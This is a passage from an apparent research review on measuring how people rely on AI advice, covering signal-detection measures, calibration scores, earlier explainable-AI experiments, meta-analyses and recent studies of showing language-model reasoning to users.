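False trust is 14/90, or 15.6%, with A and 18/96, or 18.8%, with B. It is useful for estimating how many errors will get past the supervisor, but it is a poor measure of how well the supervisor catches them. Suppose interface C makes the person suspicious only of right answers, so they accept 56 right answers and the same 14 wrong ones as with A. False trust rises to 20%, although the person accepts no more errors. False trust also depends on the AI's error rate. Accepting everything gives 20% here but 50% in Palod and colleagues' study, where half of the answers were wrong.

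### Discrimination and response bias

An interface can change how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, how readily they accept any answer, or both. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that right answers seem more convincing on average, but that some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. It also assumes that people accept every answer that seems convincing enough to pass some threshold.

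The distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold is the response bias, c. Researchers calculate both from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its mean, and z(0.95) is 1.645 because 95% of the curve lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

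- With A, d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.70) = 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12, and c = −1.08.
- With B, d′ = z(0.975) − z(0.90) = 1.960 − 1.282 = 0.68, and c = −1.62.

A d′ of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and a negative c means the person leans towards accepting. B therefore makes the person readier to accept answers and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. If B had changed only the threshold and left d′ at 1.12, the 96 accepted answers would have included about 79 right ones and 17 wrong ones, and correct judgments would have stayed at about 82. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that, in general, accuracy and agreement do not reveal whether an interface has moved people's threshold.

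A leaning towards acceptance is not a fault in itself. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the threshold that gives the most correct judgments is

best c = ln(share of wrong answers / share of right answers) / d′.

With A, the best threshold is ln(0.2/0.8)/1.12, or −1.24, close to the person's actual −1.08. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best threshold moves to 0, and the same person is far too lenient. Researchers can measure c, but to judge whether it is appropriate, they must also consider how bad each kind of mistake is.

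Researchers differ on what counts as the signal in signal detection theory. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat accepting correct advice as a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice as a "false alarm". In research on oversight, the signal is usually a problem in the AI's output or behaviour, so a hit is catching an error and a false alarm is reporting an error that does not exist. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues of risk or problematic behaviour. Switching between the two definitions of the signal leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

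In a small sample, someone may accept every wrong answer, which makes W equal 1 and z(W) infinite, so researchers adjust extreme rates. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces rates of 0 and 1 with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Either adjustment can give a positive d′ to someone who has no discrimination. A person who accepts all 100 answers in the example gets a d′ of about 0.5, close to B's 0.68, because the adjustment lowers the acceptance rate more for the 20 wrong answers than for the 80 right ones. This problem disappears when a study uses equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

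One person's d′ is also imprecise. The drop of 0.44 from A to B is smaller than its standard error of about 0.6, so researchers would need many participants to be confident that B is worse.

### What the person would have answered alone

Someone may accept an AI's correct answer because they checked the reasoning or because they already had the same answer in mind. Measures that use only the final decision can't tell these cases apart, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) consider a major weakness in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They have people answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again, so the first answer shows whether the person already agreed with the AI.

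| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Final answer matches the AI's, with A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 13 | 13 | 13 |

In 73 of the 100 cases, the person agreed with the AI before seeing its answer. The switch rate leaves these out:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements.

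It is 63% (17/27) with A and 85% (23/27) with B. Like the agreement rate, it counts switches to wrong and right answers equally.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

In the earlier question about the Hubble telescope, the AI's answer was 33 years and the correct answer was 35. Someone who first guesses 37 and settles on 34 after seeing the AI's answer has moved three of the four years towards the advice, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0.5 would have made the person exactly right, while a weight of 1 would have left them no more accurate than before. The weight measures only influence, not accuracy. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and because the formula ignores direction, someone who moves away from the advice, from 37 to 41, also gets a weight of 1.

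Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that take correctness into account:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

Relative AI reliance rises from 16/20 (80%) with A to 18/20 (90%) with B, while relative self-reliance falls from 6/7 (86%) to 2/7 (29%). Either figure alone is misleading, because someone who always switches scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with those showing only which features mattered, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

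Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half of the reviews. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance changed little (71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them).

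In the group without highlighting, people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (a self-reliance of 71.9%) and to right advice 29.6% of the time. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI said, so these figures do not support the researchers' interpretation that high self-reliance shows people could recognise wrong advice. The averages imply a d′ of about 0.04 for this group and 0.23 for the group with highlighted words.

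Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance in ten datasets of more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and show a bias towards rejecting the AI's answer. They come only from disagreements, where d′ can differ greatly from its value across all answers. In the example, d′ among disagreements is 1.91 for A and 0.72 for B, compared with 1.12 and 0.68 across all answers.

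People who keep their own answer also don't necessarily distrust the AI. He et al. found that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI, so low relative AI reliance may reflect too much self-confidence.

Asking for a first answer has two drawbacks in studies of supervision. First, it can change the behaviour under study. He and colleagues describe research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's advice effectively reduced overreliance. Second, Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake. With A, 13 of the 14 wrong answers that were accepted are such cases. Excluding them makes sense for studying persuasion, because the AI did not change the person's mind. But a supervisor is supposed to catch errors, including those they would have made themselves, and displayed reasoning might have revealed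 these errors.

### Comparison with an ideal user

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal user who sees the question, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. The ideal user knows how likely each answer is to be right and picks the one more likely to be right. Unlike the measures above, this comparison shows how well anyone could have done with the same information.

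The framework's baseline is the score for always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is higher. In the example, the person alone gets 67 right and the AI gets 80, so the baseline is 80. The benchmark is the ideal user's score. At best, the ideal user resolves all 27 disagreements correctly and scores 60 + 20 + 7 = 87. The 13 shared mistakes remain because neither answer is right. Combining the person with the AI can therefore add at most seven correct answers to the baseline.

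Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall into two parts. They calculate what an ideal user would score if required to follow the AI in as many disagreements as the person did.

- With A, the person followed the AI in 17 disagreements. An ideal user with that limit would score 60 + 17 + 7 = 84. The person scored 82.
- With B, the person followed it in 23. An ideal user would have to accept three wrong answers and would score 60 + 20 + 4 = 84. The person scored 80.

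The gap between 87 and 84 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely or too often. It is 3/7 (43%) of the possible gain from combining the person and the AI, for both interfaces. The gap between 84 and the person's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. It is 2/7 (29%) of the possible gain with A and 4/7 (57%) with B, so with B the two losses add up to the whole possible gain.

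Guo and colleagues define overreliance and underreliance by the total number of times a person follows the AI. The ideal user follows it in 20 of the 27 disagreements, so the person underrelies on the AI with A (17) and overrelies on it with B (23). The person accepted 70% of the wrong answers with A, but most of those were mistakes the person and the AI shared, so they don't count as disagreements. The definition also avoids a puzzle that Guo and colleagues found in earlier research. Human-AI teams often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed it more, but researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting its mistakes.

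The method distinguishes following the AI too often from following it on the wrong questions, two problems that need different remedies. In an earlier study, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with AI advice, and suspected that explanations did not help because they led people to overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between them and the ideal user came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust it less overall would have done little to close that gap.

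The benchmark is the framework's main weakness. The score of 87 is valid only if the question and the two answers contain enough information to settle every disagreement, which may be false. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating the experimental data as fully representative, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and learning the best choice for each group. They report that their conclusions hold under both. The framework's ideal user also cannot find an answer that neither the person nor the AI gave, so the framework would undervalue a reasoning display that helped people correct mistakes they shared with the AI.

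### Confidence in each answer

Every measure so far counts accepting an answer at 55% confidence the same as accepting it at 99%. Many studies therefore ask people how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose the person in the example states 90% for every answer they accept and 40% for every answer they reject. A second person reads nothing and states the AI's average accuracy, 80%, for every answer, like the user in the first section who always stated 70%.

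| | Interface A | Interface B | Always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 85% | 88% | 80% |
| Calibration bias | +5 points | +8 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Area under the curve | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Calibration bias is mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. Positive values mean overconfidence, although some studies subtract the other way round. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), in which people predicted their own test scores, uses the actual score minus the prediction, so positive values mean underestimation. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Someone who is 20 points too confident on half of the answers and 20 points too doubtful on the other half has a bias of zero.

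Expected calibration error avoids this problem. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use it to measure people's confidence in their own predictions. Researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

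With A, 84.4% of the answers rated at 90% confidence are right, as are exactly 40% of those rated at 40%. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, so it is 0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.05. The person who always says 80% gets a perfect score because 80% of the answers are right. The result depends on how researchers group the confidence ratings into bins.

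The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = mean of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Accepting a wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and accepting a right one adds only 0.01. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so on its own it does not show which one is at fault. A beats the person who always says 80%, but B does slightly worse. For someone using interface B, it would have been better to ignore the reasoning and quote the AI's average accuracy.

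The area under the curve (AUC) measures only discrimination. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. With A, a right answer gets 90% and a wrong one 40% in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of pairs. Another 68% of pairs are ties, so the area is 0.285 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

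AUC uses only the order of the ratings. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. Their AUC is perfect, but they are massively overconfident about their errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that developers can often correct an AI's poor calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence scores, but improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Similarly, a manager who knows that a reviewer is always wrong when they state 99% can still use the reviewer's ratings.

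When people rate their own answers, AUC can be calculated only for those with both right and wrong answers, and on short tests people often lack one or the other. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, which used a six-question test, the researchers had to exclude 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI from this analysis because they had answered everything right or everything wrong. This removed the best and worst performers, so the remaining participants are not a random sample.

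Some studies show people the AI's own confidence and call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI more when that confidence is high. Ma and colleagues object that an AI's confidence may not match its correctness, and that many studies using this standard improved reliance but not people's final decisions.

### How researchers use these measures

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance. Underreliance, agreement and switching each appeared in 8 studies. Some studies, including the one by He and colleagues, reported several of these measures.

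The reviewers group the studies by three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take the "traditional" view, which considers only whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Ten take Schemmer and colleagues' view, which considers only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. Two take the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which labels all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental. A mistake that the person and the AI share counts as overreliance under the first view, does not count under the second, and is "detrimental reliance" under the third.

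As a result, the same behaviour can produce very different figures for "overreliance". The first row below follows the traditional view, the second follows Schemmer and colleagues' view, and the third uses the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix.

| Overreliance as a share of | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers | 14/20 = 70% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Cases where the person was right and the AI wrong | 1/7 = 14% | 5/7 = 71% |
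| All initial disagreements | 1/27 = 4% | 5/27 = 19% |

All three definitions rank A ahead of B, but a reader who compared 70% from one study with 4% from another would conclude that the first interface was disastrous and the second nearly harmless. The formulas need checking too, since the same appendix prints the fraction for weight of advice upside down and gives a faulty formula for relative self-reliance. Studies can best guard against these problems by publishing the counts of right and wrong answers that participants accepted, from which anyone can recalculate the agreement rate, R, W, false trust, d′ and c.

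The reviewers also point out that researchers developed these measures mostly for classification tasks, where the advice is right or wrong and people accept or reject it. They call for measures suited to generative AI, whose output may have no single correct version, and to systems that let people contest or change the advice. Supervising reasoning often involves both. If someone corrects one step of a trace, keeps the rest and gets a better but still imperfect answer, none of the formulas above can score this case properly.

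### Three meanings of trust in proportion to accuracy

The claim that a display makes trust proportional to accuracy can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

Calibration may mean that people trust accurate systems more than inaccurate ones. Researchers test this by giving different groups AIs of different accuracy and comparing the groups' questionnaire scores, average confidence or acceptance rates. Scharowski and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their videos of accurate and inaccurate chatbots. People can pass such a test without being able to spot errors. Someone who knows that an AI is 80% accurate and accepts 80% of its answers at random has an acceptance rate that matches its accuracy exactly. Out of 100 answers, they would accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones on average. Their d′ would be 0, and they would judge 68 answers correctly, compared with 80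 if they had accepted everything.

The claim may also mean that people trust an AI's right answers more than its wrong ones. The relevant measures are R and W together, d′, and the area under the curve. The study has to include both right and wrong answers from the same system. By this standard, interface A is better than B. This meaning matters most to a supervisor who can only accept or reject answers.

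Lastly, it may mean that people trust sound reasoning more than faulty reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. Puduppully and colleagues showed that a model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps. A person who accepts such an answer has made a correct judgment by every formula in this section, even if they believed each false step. To test this, researchers have to vary the steps while keeping the answer the same, and ask about the steps separately. Raees and Papangelis report that Morrison and colleagues extended Schemmer and colleagues' approach to cover cases where only the AI's answer or only its explanation is right.

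This third kind of proportion may be the hardest to achieve, because people have less incentive to check an AI's reasoning when they like its conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with the conclusion can reduce this scrutiny. A supervisor who already expects the right answer may then approve a faulty method that may give a wrong answer on the next question.

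## What did earlier studies of AI explanations find?

Before language models wrote out their reasoning, most AI systems that advised people were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, or recommenders, which suggest items. They gave a label or a number, which developers explained by adding a confidence score, highlighting the words that had influenced the result, charting each factor's contribution or showing similar cases. Many hoped that people would follow the advice when the explanation made sense and distrust it otherwise. Experiments from about 2018 onwards mostly found that people did not do this.

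### Accuracy figures and confidence scores

The simplest thing to tell people about an AI is how often it is right. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked laypeople to predict the outcomes of speed dates, showed them a model's prediction and let them revise their own. The researchers varied both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected participants' reported trust in the model and how often they switched to its prediction, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy. People's trust therefore responds to a system's overall accuracy, but they cannot use that accuracy to identify which predictions to reject.

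Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants first judged alone and then could use an AI's prediction. Some also saw a confidence score for each case, which showed how often the AI was right on similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. These participants switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Among participants who saw no scores, switching hardly varied with the AI's confidence.

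The confidence scores did not make final predictions more accurate, however. The AI was right in 75% of cases and people alone in 65%, and on average the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When a person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the AI was more likely to be right even when its confidence was low. A low score made people more likely to rely on their own judgment, which was even less accurate.

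In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence scores with a chart of how much each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. Participants were no longer more likely to switch to the AI's prediction when the AI was more confident. The researchers suspect that participants checked only whether the main factor was sensible, and marital status looked sensible whether or not the AI was confident. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

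### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Several earlier experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With a gap this large, people can improve simply by accepting more of the AI's advice.

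Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer. For test questions, it was a written argument of at most two sentences.

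On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's preferred answer improved accuracy by 5% when that answer was wrong. People could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on that task, which may have taught participants to be careful.

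Participants' opinions of the AI's help were more favourable than their results. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw highlights chosen by a person rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw just the AI's answer and confidence. When the AI was unsure, the highlights also marked a phrase supporting the opposing answer.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment with about 300 people. AI advice slightly raised participants' confidence in their decisions, but there was no evidence that explanations raised it further.

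### A model with nothing hidden

Highlighted words show only roughly how a classifier works, so a fuller explanation might have helped more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. Its shorter version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. Some participants saw the formula, which was the model's entire calculation, and others saw only the price it gave.

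People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what price the model would give, which suggests that they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the prices from a longer, hidden formula. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, making it far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screen.

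This result held up in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average, but not in a third, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a fourth experiment, they showed some participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula did worse, as before. The warning improved estimates, and the formula then made no significant difference. People could evidently correct the price once they were told about the layout, but this does not prove that distraction had made them miss it.

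The result is based on a few unusual apartments and one kind of mistake. Still, it shows that people can have a faithful account of how a model works, understand it, and miss an error that the account reveals.

### Ratings that favoured the worse display

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people which ones they trust, or by testing whether people can predict the AI's answer from them. The prediction test is called a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the AI is meant to support. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared both methods with how well people made the real decision.

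Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 65 other people saw the AI's answer with both kinds of explanation, one after the other, and made their own judgement about the fat content.

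| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the real task, people trusted the AI more with the ingredient list but caught fewer of its mistakes. The questions were yes-or-no, so missing a mistake meant accepting it, and people accepted 52% of wrong answers with the list and 37% with the similar plates. The averages imply a d′ of about 0.8 for the list and 1.1 for the plates. Trust ratings in the proxy task happened to favour the plates, the better display, but people predicted the AI's answer equally well with both (64%), so the proxy task did not show that people would accept more errors with the list. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main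 results.

Explanations helped overall in this study. People were right 74% of the time with them, 68% with the AI's answer alone and 46% with no AI. But they would have been right 75% of the time by accepting every AI answer.

The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while they made the real decision, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, asking people to think aloud, a common way to test interfaces, can hide the inattention that researchers need to measure.

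Trust ratings may not depend on whether an explanation has any content. Psychologists had found that people comply with a request more often when it comes with a reason, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested this idea with a prototype that recommended meals. The 30 participants received either no explanation, a real one or one that conveyed no information, and the empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. With about ten people per group, the study could have missed a considerable difference, so the result is only suggestive.

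### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Because the studies use different scales, researchers first convert each result into an effect size. For differences between groups, a common choice is Hedges' g:

g = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation of scores,

with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

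*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

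Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size (g) of −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. It did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without.

These figures don't rule out an effect of explanations. The conditions with and without explanations often came from different experiments, with different tasks, systems and participants. The scores also measure overall performance, so if explanations lead people to accept more advice, both right and wrong, the benefit and the harm can cancel out and leave g unchanged. Finally, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone reflects something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a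 poor forecast for any particular interface.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. In one experiment they discuss, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. These results are discouraging for supervisors who check an AI's work on problems they could not solve themselves.

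The other meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), pooled 90 studies, mainly of non-generative AI, and found an average correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22). Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment where half of the participants saw an explanation, the same correlation would mean that their trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher than that of the other half.

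The correlation does not show whether the AI deserved the additional trust. A display that raised trust in right and wrong answers equally could produce the same 0.20 as one that raised trust only in right answers. Where a study only asked people how explainable and how trustworthy they found a system, existing trust could also have raised the explainability ratings, because people who already trust a system may judge its explanations generously. Atf and Lewis also report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. These methods do not easily yield a correlation, so it is not entirely clear what the average represents.

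### When the model writes the explanation

Unlike most of these displays, written reasoning contains factual claims that a supervisor can check. A reader can look up a claim that Hubble was launched in 1992, for example, whereas a highlighted word or a bar in a chart makes no claim about the world. Text can also contain arguments for a wrong answer, which a bar chart can hardly do. The apartment formula certainly produced the price, but a language model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

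Of these older explanations, the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' law school task are the closest to a model's reasoning. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote equally concise ones for the wrong options. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an argument for its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence. When describing how they had worked, only 2% mentioned using the arguments to check the AI, fewer than with the highlighted reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the arguments took more effort to verify. The result may not apply to reasoning traces, because a person wrote these arguments and they were far shorter than most traces.

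*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and code the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways and they did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Explanations may also have increased the gains only by leading people to accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were, as in the experiments Bansal and colleagues criticised.

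## Does showing an AI's reasoning raise trust only when the AI is right?

Many earlier kinds of explanation led people to accept more of an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Four experiments from late 2025 and 2026 tested how people respond to the step-by-step reasoning that language models now show. Three compared showing the reasoning with showing only the answer, and in all three, people who saw the reasoning trusted the AI more or accepted more of its answers. Only one of the three reports results for right and wrong answers separately. In that experiment, seeing the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, although the researchers summarised their results differently. The groups were too small for this finding to be conclusive.

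### When the person knows something the AI does not

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged new candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on education and experience. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. Every correct decision earned a small bonus.

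After 20 candidates, participants also received a score for each candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. Fit had the largest weight in the formula that determined the correct decisions. Raising fit from 1 to 5 added 6 points to a candidate's total, compared with 4.8 for experience and 4 for education. The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit score but less accurate than people with it. Participants therefore had good reason to overrule the AI more often in the second half.

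One group saw only the recommendation, after a short wait with a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw one reason for the recommendation, and a third saw three.

| | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, fit unknown | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, fit known | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

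All groups agreed with the AI less once they knew the fit score, but the drop was smaller for people who saw reasoning. People who saw reasoning followed the AI on about 16.3 of the last 20 candidates, compared with 15.5 for people who saw none. Their accuracy also improved significantly less once they knew the score. Showing three reasons was no more persuasive than showing one.

Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that visible reasoning makes people trust the AI too much and rely less on their own knowledge. They use "trust" to mean agreement with the AI's recommendations. They gave a trust questionnaire only before the task, to check that the groups were alike. Over the course of 40 candidates, the AI's reasons may have taught participants to interpret the past decisions as the AI did, which would have brought their own first decisions closer to its recommendations. Agreement would then rise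 even if nobody deferred to the AI.

The accuracy figures are better evidence of harm. If people are more accurate than the AI on yes-or-no decisions, they are right in most disagreements, so deferring to it more often will usually lower their accuracy. However, each group's gain is measured from its own accuracy in the first half, when reasoning had helped slightly. Part of the 3.2-point difference between no reasoning and three reasons may therefore come from the higher starting accuracy of the group shown three reasons.

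Participants also read a rewritten version of Gemini's reasoning, not the raw trace. The researchers had a model restate it in the first person as reasons supporting the final decision. For the one-reason version, they told the model to avoid conclusions like "difficult to decide". Such rewriting can remove doubts and false starts that might have warned readers, so the experiment is a better test of the polished summaries in commercial products than of full traces.

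### Answers, summaries and full traces

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the law school admission test, with a chatbot beside each problem. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem and could send as many more as they liked. The baseline group received only answers, a second group also received a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full trace and had to press a button to see the answer.

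| Measure | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| System Usability Scale (0–100) | 78.5 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

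Trust was about 0.2 points higher (a little under a third of a standard deviation) in both groups that saw reasoning, and both differences were significant. The researchers chose problems on which each model was right five times out of ten, so differences in accuracy do not explain the extra trust. The summary did not help people solve more problems.

After each problem, participants who saw reasoning also rated their confidence in the model's answer from 0 to 100. The average was 77 with summaries and 78 with full traces, although the models were right only half the time. These ratings are not strictly probabilities, but the wording of the question is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 25 points. The answer-only group did not rate the model's answers, so it is unclear whether seeing the reasoning caused the gap.

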